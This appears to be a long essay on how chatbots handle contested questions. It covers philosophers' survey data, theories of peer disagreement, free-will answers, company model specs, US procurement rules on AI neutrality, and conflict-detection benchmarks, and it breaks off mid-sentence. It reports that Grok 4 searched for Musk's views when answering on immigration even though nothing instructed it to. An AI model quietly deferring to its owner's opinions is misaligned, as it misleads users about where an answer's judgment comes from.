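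These shares are good evidence about which views philosophers take seriously. They are useful because Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about how opinion was distributed in their own profession. A model should therefore be wary of passing remarks in its sources that "most philosophers now reject" a view.

The shares don't give the probability that a view is true. Physicalism had 900 supporters and non-physicalism 556. If each of them judged independently and had the same probability *r* of being right, and the odds were even beforehand, the odds in favour of physicalism would be

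odds = (*r* / (1 − *r*))³⁴⁴

where 344 is the difference between the two counts. If *r* is 0.51, the odds are about 950,000 to 1 in favour of physicalism. If *r* is 0.49, they are 950,000 to 1 against. Nobody knows which side of one half philosophers fall on for this question, and they don't judge independently, since they read the same papers and teach one another. The survey's organisers left open whether philosophy converges on the truth at all.

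A chatbot can usually give specialists more weight than other academics on a scientific question, but this is harder to justify on a contested philosophical one. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) reports that 77.8 per cent of surveyed specialists in philosophy of religion endorsed theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers. The specialists may know better arguments, or people who already believe in God may be more likely to choose the subject. The survey can't separate these explanations, so an answer that cites either group should mention the other.

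The survey's results also depend on who was asked. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 23 per cent completed the survey. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and 80 per cent placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities. Adjusting for gender and specialism moved few results by more than three points, and the result for compatibilism by less than one. But no adjustment can supply the views of philosophers who weren't invited, such as those who publish only in Chinese or Arabic. A model citing the survey should therefore say "most philosophers in a survey of mainly English-speaking departments" rather than "most philosophers".

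### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers have debated whether anyone should hold a firm view when well-informed people are divided. They have focused mainly on disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. In Elga's example, you think Horse A won a close race, and a friend who is as good a judge as you thinks Horse B did. If you stayed 70 per cent confident that you were right after every such dispute, after ten of them you would think you had been right in about seven, and conclude that you were the better judge. Elga considers that absurd, because nobody has checked any of the results.

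One objection to giving a peer's opinion as much weight as your own is that it makes people spineless. Philosophers have able colleagues on every side of most questions, so they would have to suspend judgment on nearly everything that interests them. Elga replies that messy disputes rarely involve peers, meaning people you consider as reliable as yourself on the subject. Someone who disagrees with you about abortion probably disagrees about many related questions too, and if you think they are wrong about those, you don't consider them a peer on abortion. This reply lets people keep their convictions, but it also gives them an excuse to discount anyone who disagrees with them often enough.

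David Christensen defended a similar position in 2007, in one of the early statements of what *More hope for conciliationism* calls the conciliatory view. On this view, learning that a peer disagrees with you should make you significantly less confident. In his best-known case, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates shares of $43 while the other calculates $45. Each should become much less sure, even the one who added correctly. Christensen's reason is that you have to assess the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning under dispute. Otherwise you could dismiss any opponent by pointing out that your own argument shows they are wrong.

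The rule has awkward exceptions. If the friend announces a share larger than the whole bill, you needn't move halfway toward that figure. Christensen and Elga both tried to explain why such a friend isn't a peer on that occasion. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, agrees with their conclusion but finds both explanations inadequate.

*Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (Kelly, 2010) rejects the equal weight view because it ignores how well each side judged the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to a degree of 30 per cent, but two people misread it and arrive at 70 and 90. If they split the difference, both move to 80, which the equal weight view would count as reasonable. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and arguments and the conclusions others have reached. Someone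 who judged the evidence correctly may therefore move less than someone who misjudged it.

Kelly also argues that equal weight depends on the strong assumption that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence. Without it, two people with slightly different levels of confidence could both be reasonable, and neither would have to change their confidence. In the PhilPapers survey, 70 per cent of those who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 per cent denied it. Defenders of equal weight can't easily dismiss that majority, because their own view tells them to take disagreement into account.

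The same difficulty arises for the equal weight view itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the view, so its supporters should become less confident of it. A supporter who is 90 per cent confident of the view and meets a peer who is 10 per cent confident would drop to 50 per cent, and would then have little reason to keep applying it. Elga answered in a later paper that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs must exempt itself, because a rule that recommended its own replacement would give inconsistent instructions. This avoids the contradiction, but the exemption looks convenient. The objection shows that it is hard to be confident of the equal weight view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

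A chatbot reporting a dispute is in a different position from the people having it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* notes that someone looking at two peers from outside would see no reason to favour either. If the equal weight view is right, a chatbot that reports how independent, well-informed judges divide has told the reader most of what matters. If Kelly is right, the reader also needs the arguments. A useful precaution, based on Christensen's principle, is to decide who counts as an expert before checking which side they are on.

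The debate matters more for a chatbot that states a view. Under the equal weight view, it could be hardly more confident in compatibilism than the experts are as a group. Kelly would allow more confidence if the model had assessed the arguments well, but a model that had assessed them badly could be just as confident. Christensen would ask for some independent reason to trust the model's judgment, and such reasons are scarce on questions with no outcome to check.

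### Signed and open encyclopedias

If the reader needs the arguments, the model needs a source that states them accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invites specialists to write its entries, has other specialists review them and publishes them under their authors' names. Anyone can edit Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects, usually under a pseudonym.

A signed entry may reflect its author's views. Timothy O'Connor and Christopher Franklin, who wrote the Stanford entry on free will, have both defended libertarianism, a minority view in the survey. Kadri Vihvelin, who wrote the entry on arguments for incompatibilism, is a compatibilist. Either entry may still be fair, and an opponent who takes an argument seriously can state it very well. But a reader who knows the authors' views can check the passages those views might have influenced, and a chatbot can attribute a judgment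 to the person who made it.

Wikipedia's readers seldom know who wrote a paragraph or whether that person had studied the subject. But they can see the edit history and the talk page, whereas reviewers' objections to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy normally stay private. Wikipedia bans original research, so an editor who spots a weak argument has to find a published critic, while a Stanford author can explain what is wrong with it.

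A chatbot explaining a disputed doctrine should usually take the arguments from signed entries, preferably two by authors on different sides, and check Wikipedia for positions or objections those entries omit. This advice is based on how the two works are produced. Specialists could test it by grading matched articles from both without knowing which work each came from.

### Three answers about free will

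A user asks whether people have free will. A chatbot could report the survey:

> Philosophers disagree about free will. In a 2020 survey, 59 per cent favoured compatibilism, 19 per cent favoured libertarianism and 11 per cent thought there was no free will.

This is accurate, and it gives each view its due weight. But someone who didn't already know the arguments would learn nothing about why anyone holds these views. A one-sided answer gives reasons:

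> No. Your choices come from your brain, which obeys the laws of physics. Given your genes, your upbringing and everything else that came before, you could not have chosen differently. If some events in the brain are random, that doesn't make you free, because nobody controls a random event. The feeling of choosing freely is an illusion.

Its conclusion might be true. The trouble is the step from "your choice had causes" to "your choice wasn't free", which most of the surveyed philosophers reject and which the answer doesn't mention. A third answer sets out where the disagreements lie:

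> Philosophers disagree, mostly about what free will requires. Nearly all of them accept that people weigh up reasons and act on them. The main dispute is whether you could be free if the past and the laws of nature settled everything you do. Compatibilists think so, as long as you act on your own reasons and nobody forces or manipulates you. Their opponents reply that you control neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, so you don't control what follows from them. Those opponents disagree about whether anyone is free. Libertarians think some choices aren't settled in advance and are still up to the person. Sceptics answer that such a choice would be a matter of luck. In a 2020 survey of mainly English-speaking philosophers, 59 per cent favoured compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. You can see where you stand by asking whether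 someone whose choice was inevitable could still deserve blame for it.

The third answer is better because it identifies the cruxes, the points on which changing one's mind would change the conclusion. A user who thinks an inevitable choice can still deserve blame has a reason to take compatibilism seriously, while one who doesn't can go on to the argument about luck. The answer also shows why a discovery in physics might not end the debate, since sceptics think undetermined choices wouldn't be free either.

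It can still mislead. Putting determinism first hides a more radical form of scepticism. Galen Strawson argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for their actions, whether or not determinism is true, because nobody creates the character they act from. The closing question also treats freedom and blame as inseparable, but John Martin Fischer thinks people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism means they could never have done anything else. A neat classification looks complete, so a reader may not suspect that someone chose how to divide the positions. One more sentence, saying that some sceptics think determinism is irrelevant, would fix the worst omission.

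### How models answer these questions

Models tend to agree with each other more than philosophers do. The philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers survey and found that they often agreed on questions that divide the profession, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*. The models also favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, whereas 48 per cent of the philosophers thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products. In an informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, one model chose the "B-theory" of time, on which no moment is specially present, and gave a one-line reason. Only 38 per cent of philosophers chose that view. The prompt had asked for the model's opinion, so the model didn't fail to report the dispute, but its answer shows how easily a model can give a simple reply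 to a question that divides philosophers.

Shi and Haupt tested whether models could stand in for individual philosophers. They gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they had studied, and asked each model to answer the survey as each philosopher. The average variance in answers to a question was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every simulated philosopher on ten questions.

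The models also exaggerated differences between specialisms. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason (how people reason about what to do). The gap averaged 69 points in the models' answers.

Shi and Haupt conclude that models impose an artificial consensus, but making a best guess about each person would produce part of this effect anyway. If the profiles contain nothing about free will, the best guess for each of the 277 people is compatibilism, so the answers won't vary. Similarly, if 60 per cent of specialists and 35 per cent of others hold a view, guessing the more likely answer for each person turns a gap of 25 points into one of 100. The researchers also used a setting that picks the model's most probable answer. The study is good evidence against replacing a panel of philosophers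 with simulated ones, but it doesn't show that a model would misreport the split if a user asked about it directly.

*Can Machines Philosophize?* found a milder version of the same pattern. In the 2025 study, a model impersonated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science and rated statements about whether science describes reality. On average, its answers were similar to those of the people it impersonated, but they leaned less towards scientific realism and were more coherent.

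The views that models express can also depend on a short instruction. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models 42 multiple-choice questions covering 119 positions on topics such as human nature, knowledge and morality. Across ten rounds, the models agreed on about half of the positions. Telling them "You are a philosopher" shifted their answers towards the view that reality is spiritual. A 171-word prompt based on contemplative ideas, such as mindfulness and boundless care, moved more than half of the positions and made the models more likely to endorse determinism. The questions forced a choice, so some of the movement may have come from models that had no settled answer. Either way, a company that adds a few lines to its chatbot's instructions could unintentionally change what the chatbot tells users about free will.

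### Should a model give its own view?

The best argument for a model stating its leaning is that philosophy consists largely of testing positions against someone who will defend them. A user who has read the survey and the main arguments may want to know which argument is weaker and why, and a list of views doesn't help with that. No answer is completely neutral, so stating the leaning also lets the user allow for it.

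However, one model gives its opinion to millions of people, and other models are likely to give a similar one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects this with "knowledge collapse", in which the information available to people progressively narrows as they come to rely on AI systems. This would harm philosophy more than most subjects, because philosophy has no experiments to revive an idea that people have stopped discussing.

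A model's stated view may also not be informative. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that developers have an incentive to train models to deny being conscious, whether or not they are. If so, the denial is not evidence either way. Developers probably train views on free will less deliberately, but a contemplative prompt changed models' views on determinism, which suggests that they may not hold them firmly.

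Philosophers' doubts about models are weaker evidence. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) presents Dan Kaufman's argument that philosophy depends on human responses that models lack. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised answers. As the scholars came to recognise the systems' formal competence, they "sharpened the boundaries" around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have noticed a real limitation, or they may have moved the standard as the systems met it, but either way an argument's validity doesn't depend on who produced it.

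That suggests treating arguments and conclusions differently. A chatbot should readily say that an argument begs the question or rests on an ambiguous word, since the user can check the criticism. It should be slower to announce whether free will exists. The mapped answer is the better default, and if the user then asks what the model thinks, it can reply:

> I lean towards compatibilism. The argument that we aren't free because we don't control the past seems to me to assume that freedom requires that kind of control, which is the point in dispute. But many philosophers would disagree, and a differently worded question might have led me to another answer. If other chatbots agree with me, that isn't much extra evidence, because they learned from similar text.

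## What companies and governments tell models to do

A developer's written instructions partly determine whether a chatbot offers a view on free will or any other contested question. Some developers publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave and use it in training. They also write system prompts, instructions that a chatbot receives at the start of every conversation. The US government now sets neutrality rules for the models it buys.

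### Three companies' documents

OpenAI's guidance for its models is called the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and is organised under five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". The detailed rules on objectivity in the October 2025 version are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

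Anthropic published the current form of *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It uses the document to train its Claude models and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts and rewrites them often. The wording discussed here dates from May and July 2025.

### Facts, values and experts

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI (2025)), in a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", tells models to rely on evidence and reliable sources for questions of fact and to make any uncertainty clear. On questions of value, they should put each main view in its strongest form and endorse none. Where several views compete, they should explain how much support each has and give each attention in proportion to its support, which is close to Wikipedia's due weight rule. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, which models should plainly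 call wrong.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to hold back mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, for example on the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so even if some people dislike the answer. The constitution explicitly rules out false balance. But it doesn't make expert consensus the test of clear evidence, and it says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts.

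xAI is the most suspicious of established opinion. Its May 2025 prompt warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July, the company told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. An unofficial copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), adds that the support must be empirical and not anecdotal. That is a sensible standard for a model that weighs evidence well, but the published wording doesn't tell Grok to start from what most specialists think.

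### Which sources to trust

None of the three companies gives its models a public list of approved outlets like Wikipedia's. OpenAI asks for reliable sources but lets the model decide which ones qualify. Anthropic tells Claude to be sceptical of low-quality websites, so Claude has to make much the same decision.

xAI's July prompt is more specific. When a controversial question requires a search, Grok should look for sources representing all parties and assume that "subjective viewpoints" from the media are biased. The unofficial copy extends this to users of X, the social network. The rule covers opinions and not a newspaper's factual reporting, so Grok has to separate the two. That is hard when the dispute is over whether a statement is a fact or an opinion, as it was for the editors of "Gaza genocide".

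Searching for the views of all parties to a dispute guards against hearing only one side, but a party isn't necessarily a good source on the dispute. In the dam dispute, this search would bring in both governments but might omit the boundary lawyers, who belong to neither.

### When a model may give its own opinion

OpenAI's 2025 rules tell models not to endorse a side on questions of value. The 2026 version gives the same caution more generally, warning that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" replaces people's judgment with its own.

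Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that the model generally shouldn't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for one, Claude may decline while acknowledging that it has a view. Under the constitution, Claude is freer to state a leaning on free will than on abortion, because free will is hardly a hot-button issue.

Grok's prompt gives the model the most freedom. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows changes to these prompts, quotes a line that xAI added in July 2025. In it, xAI tells Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If a user asks about those beliefs, xAI tells Grok to give its own reasoned perspective.

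xAI added the line because Grok 4 had been looking up its owner's opinions. In one case, its written reasoning on US immigration policy included a search for Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. It didn't do this when someone asked about the best kind of mango. The system prompt had never told Grok to consult Musk. xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and went looking for what the company might think. Anyone who had read only the prompt would have missed this.

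These rules are mostly defaults. A company that builds a product on Claude can adjust Claude's neutrality within limits, for instance to make a tool for practising debates. Mowshowitz notes that users can also explicitly override many of OpenAI's rules.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending.

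The order has two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

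The first principle comes close to requiring models to disclose conflicting information, at least when that information is reliable. But Vought's memo doesn't define "reliable" or mention expert consensus, so two agencies could judge the same answer differently. The second principle contains a large exception. A developer who published a slanted system prompt could argue that the exception applies because users can readily see the slant, although a slanted model would hardly be the "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that the same principle requires.

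Every vendor must supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, its training data or the wider system, which typically covers risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency would learn little from these about how a model describes a disputed war. The memo also lists more revealing information that agencies may request, including any system prompt that governs answers when reliable information is contradictory, the results of the vendor's bias tests, and changes made to comply with another government's regulations. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where they can.

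Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### From principles to contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the memo into a contract clause on 8 May 2026. Contractors must test for bias, including with pairs of matching prompts from opposite political sides where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost. A contractor that fails to comply can lose payment or, eventually, the contract. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

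Vought's memo forbids manipulating answers to favour a dogma. The wording changed in the department's clause, under which a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Read literally, that would forbid a plain answer on climate change, because saying that people have caused the warming disadvantages the view that the sun did. The clause also requires accuracy, but it doesn't specify which duty prevails when they conflict. A sensible official would put accuracy first, but a nervous contractor might not want to rely on that.

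The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has proposed its own clause. Its March 2026 draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles. In June, GSA dropped that qualification, so contractors would have to ensure that models comply (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA set a deadline of 3 August 2026 for comments on the revised proposal.

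The June draft also names ways a contractor might introduce ideological dogma, including the choice of training data, system prompts and the reference material a model retrieves. Suppose a contractor lets its chatbot retrieve material only from outlets that Wikipedia's editors rate as reliable. Someone who shares Larry Sanger's view of that list could call the filter a violation, while someone who trusts the list could reply that removing the filter would make answers less truthful.

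China has a much broader rule. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. A provider in China would therefore risk legal trouble by offering an even-handed account of the arguments for Taiwan's independence. The US principles cover only what the government buys and, at least on paper, don't prescribe an answer to any particular dispute.

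### The "Gaza genocide" article under each set of rules

Suppose a user asks whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza, and a search returns the Wikipedia article, whose first sentence states as fact that it did. The table shows what each set of rules would probably lead a model to do. None of the rules mention this dispute, so the table's entries are inferences from their wording.

| Rules | Likely answer |
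|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Attributes the charge, says how much support it has, and gives no verdict of its own |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Similar if the model thinks the evidence is ambiguous, but a plain verdict if it thinks the evidence is clear |
| xAI, July 2025 | Describes the positions of all parties, discounts media opinion, and may reach a verdict |
| Department of Energy, May 2026 | Attributes the charge, gives no verdict, and may avoid saying which view specialists favour |

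Under OpenAI's rules, a good answer would be:

> A United Nations commission, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and several human rights organisations have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Israel denies it, and some academics and governments reject or question the charge. Specialists have been moving towards agreement that it was genocide, but the International Court of Justice has not ruled.

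OpenAI's exception for human rights doesn't change this. It lets a model say that genocide is wrong, which both sides accept, but the dispute is over whether genocide took place.

Claude could give the same answer. Anthropic also asks for neutral terms, so Claude would probably write "the war in Gaza" when it wasn't discussing the charge itself. But its answer depends on whether it judges the evidence to be ambiguous. It could say "yes" if it regarded the specialists' findings as decisive, or "no" if it thought the evidence of intent fell short.

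A model that looked only for the parties' positions might write:

> Palestinian officials and some governments say that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Israel and some other governments reject the charge. The International Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

This leaves out scholars, as does the opening that Jimmy Wales proposed for the article. Grok could include them by treating them as one of the parties, and its prompt would also let it give a verdict. The shorter answer best suits the Energy Department's clause, because a reviewer could object that the longer answer's sentence about specialists disadvantages Israel's position. A contractor could reply that the sentence reports a fact about expert opinion, and that leaving it out would disadvantage the other side.

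Repeating Wikipedia's first sentence without attribution would break OpenAI's rules and probably the department's. Grok and Claude could assert the same thing only if they had concluded it from the evidence.

### Whose neutrality?

Critics of the US order say it lets the government define its own opinions as neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma. GSA's March draft did the same, and *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, describes this as consistent with the administration's broader stance. A rule isn't even-handed if it lists one side's programme as dogma and none of the other side's.

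GSA removed the example in June, which partly addresses this. But under that draft the government could still test models without warning, and would have to disclose its benchmarks only if it took action against a contractor for bias. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training models to pass them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the test penalises accurate answers. GSA could keep the current questions secret and publish old ones, along with the marking rules.

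Defenders can also say that any customer may specify what it buys, and that the order leaves other customers free to choose differently. That reply is strong if developers make a separate version for the government, but weaker if they adjust the model everyone uses. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that technology companies were already changing their policies in response to Republican complaints before Trump signed the order. Some of those changes may have corrected real bias. Axios also notes that people disagree about what counts as political bias in a model, and that a model that sticks to the facts can look biased when the facts favour one side.

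The companies face a similar complaint. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that OpenAI tried to measure political bias without defining it. Grok conveyed a company's view to users more crudely, by searching for Musk's opinions. In their defence, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all publish their instructions, so critics can quote the wording they object to. Publishing them helped less with Grok, because the prompt wasn't the source of the problem.

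OpenAI has also asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how models should behave on questions of value, and it then changed some of its rules. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. OpenAI could learn from the exercise where its rules surprise people, but it still chose which suggestions to accept and declined some of them. A larger and more varied panel would improve the rules on questions of value, but it would help less with questions of fact, because a majority of the public can be wrong about what the evidence shows.

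## Measuring balance and calibration

Written rules don't show how a model will answer, so developers and researchers also score its answers. They test whether an answer hides a conflict between the source documents, how many viewpoints it covers, whether it treats political opponents alike, and whether its confidence is justified. An answer can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

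### ConflictScore

Many older tests of accuracy count a claim as supported if any retrieved document supports it, so an answer that silently takes one side of a dispute can get full marks. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, devised a measure that checks each document separately. (Liu also led the QACC study of conflicting search results.) It has three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into short factual claims.
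2. A model compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program turns the labels into two numbers, a count and a ratio.

The count is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. For the ratio, the program divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict the claim, and averages the result over all *n* claims:

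ratio = (1/*n*) × Σ *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻)

Here *D*⁺ is the number of supporting documents and *D*⁻ the number of contradicting ones. Lower is better for both numbers.

Suppose a chatbot has read five pages about the disputed dam and its answer makes four claims.

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | In conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam belongs to country A | 3 | 2 | Yes | 0.40 |
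| A built the dam | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |
| B has run it since 1974 | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |
| The river has not moved since 1921 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |

Two of the four claims are in conflict, so the count is 0.50. The ratio is (0.40 + 0 + 0 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.29.

A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. The chatbot could therefore replace the two conflicted claims with "A claims the dam under a 1921 treaty, but B argues that the river has since moved". Pages on each side would support part of that sentence, so both scores would fall to zero.

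### How well it detects conflicts

The scores depend on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on 2,293 claims from existing datasets, 1,280 of which had documents on both sides. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 90 per cent of the conflicts and correctly labelled 98 per cent of the other claims as having none, for an overall accuracy of 93.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both reached about 93 per cent. The paper uses "well-calibrated" to describe this accuracy in detecting conflicts, which is unrelated to whether an answer's confidence is justified.

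Most of the claims without a conflict were easy to recognise. In four of the five datasets, the researchers had paired each such claim with one supporting document and two random documents on other subjects. The fifth dataset is the most realistic because it contains the web disputes that Wan and colleagues collected. On its 79 claims without a conflict, Gemini was right 84 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 71 per cent. Some of their answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the reference labels, which models had also produced. When Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of Gemini's errors across all five datasets, they attributed 28 to wrong reference labels.

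They then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 disputed questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, another asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and the most detailed told it to attribute information and point out conflicts. The table shows the percentage of claims in conflict.

| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed prompt |
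|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

About half the claims were in conflict whatever the prompt, and the ratio stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Models may be ignoring requests for balance, or the scoring may be penalizing balanced reports. If a report attributes one view to a regulator and the opposite view to a manufacturer, the software may split this into two claims, each with documents against it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a balanced report would then score badly. Someone would have to read the reports to find out which explanation is right.

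The score worked better as feedback. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. Liu and colleagues gave four models ten Google results and two possible answers for each question. They scored each model's response for conflicts, showed the model what they had found and let it answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent with this feedback, compared with 86.8 per cent when a prompt only told it to weigh the evidence carefully. Across the four models, the feedback beat that prompt by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

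Among the 221 questions on which Gemini's first response contained a conflict, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one such change from right to wrong, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. The comparison also favours the feedback somewhat, since the models with the careful prompt got only one attempt. A fairer control would have asked those models to reconsider without telling them about any conflicts.

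### Nine documents against one

ConflictScore gives every document the same weight. Suppose a chatbot retrieves nine sound documents that support a claim and one fringe page that denies it. The table shows how four possible answers would score.

| Answer | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 1 | 0.1 |
| The claim is false | 1 | 0.9 |
| Some sources support the claim and others deny it | 0 | 0 |
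| The claim is true, though one fringe page denies it | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.05 |

A plain statement of the consensus and a plain denial both get the worst possible score under the count. The false balance in the third row gets a perfect score. The fourth answer is the best, but its score depends on whether the software keeps it whole or splits it in two.

The ratio at least separates the consensus from the denial, but it is easy to distort because it counts copies. If eight more websites republish the fringe page, the ratio for the plain true answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5 (9/18).

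Weighting documents by reliability would help. If each sound document had a weight of 1 and the fringe page a weight of 0.1, the ratio would be 0.1/9.1, or about 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest such weights and tried a simple version in which a model first judged how trustworthy each document was. That raised one model's score on TruthfulQA from 85.03 to 85.19, too small a gain to show that it works. The weights would also face the same objections as Wikipedia's list of reliable outlets.

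The count also misses claims that all ten documents contradict. No document supports such a claim, so it isn't "in conflict" and the count is zero. A developer who uses the count therefore needs a separate test for wrong claims.

### Questions with several answers

Other tests start from the question and check whether the answer contains what it should. WikiContradict and CONFLICTS judge whether a response as a whole handles a disagreement properly. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) also checks whether the response identifies which answers disagree.

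Their dataset, NatConfQA, has 677 questions based on fact-checkers' collections of claims about climate and health, and 269 of the questions have conflicting answers. Each comes with five or six passages of about 250 words. In Nachshoni and colleagues' example, the question is how much the sea will rise in the coming decades, and the passages give three answers:

- several metres in 50, 100 or 200 years
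- 59 centimetres this century
- between 30 and 130 centimetres by 2100

The estimate of several metres conflicts with both of the others. Those two are compatible, because 59 lies between 30 and 130.

Two measures of recall show what a response leaves out. Answer recall is the share of the listed answers that the response gives, and conflict recall is the share of the conflicting pairs that it presents as conflicting. If a chatbot contrasts "several metres" with "59 centimetres" and omits the third estimate, its answer recall is 2/3 and its conflict recall is 1/2. Precision is the share of the answers and conflicts in the response that are in the passages, so a model can't raise its score by inventing disputes.

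The study tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. With an ordinary prompt, their conflict recall ranged from 38 per cent for GPT-4o to 68 per cent for o3, while precision was above 80 per cent for all of them, so they missed many conflicts but seldom made them up. Asking them to point out conflicts raised recall by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. That is a much bigger effect than ConflictScore found, perhaps because this test gives credit for stating a conflict no matter how the response divides it into sentences.

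Mixed questions, like the one about sea level, were the hardest. When the prompt mentioned conflicts, average conflict recall rose from 53 to 73 per cent on questions whose answers all conflicted with each other, but only from 46 to 53 per cent on mixed questions. Some models may have learned to report a disagreement without working out which answers conflict.

A person also read 160 responses to conflicting questions and found faults in 80. The most common fault, in 42 per cent of cases, was giving only one answer. In 17 per cent, the model blurred the difference, for example by averaging two numbers, and in 13 per cent it made up information to reconcile the sources. This last fault is probably the most harmful because it looks like careful work.

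The dataset doesn't record how strong the evidence is for each answer, so a response could get full marks for presenting "several metres" and the IPCC's estimate as equally well supported.

### Covering the views people hold

On questions of value, researchers often ask whether people with different opinions would find their own view in the answer. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable at a given time, and an answer is Overton-pluralistic if it includes all of them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure this as

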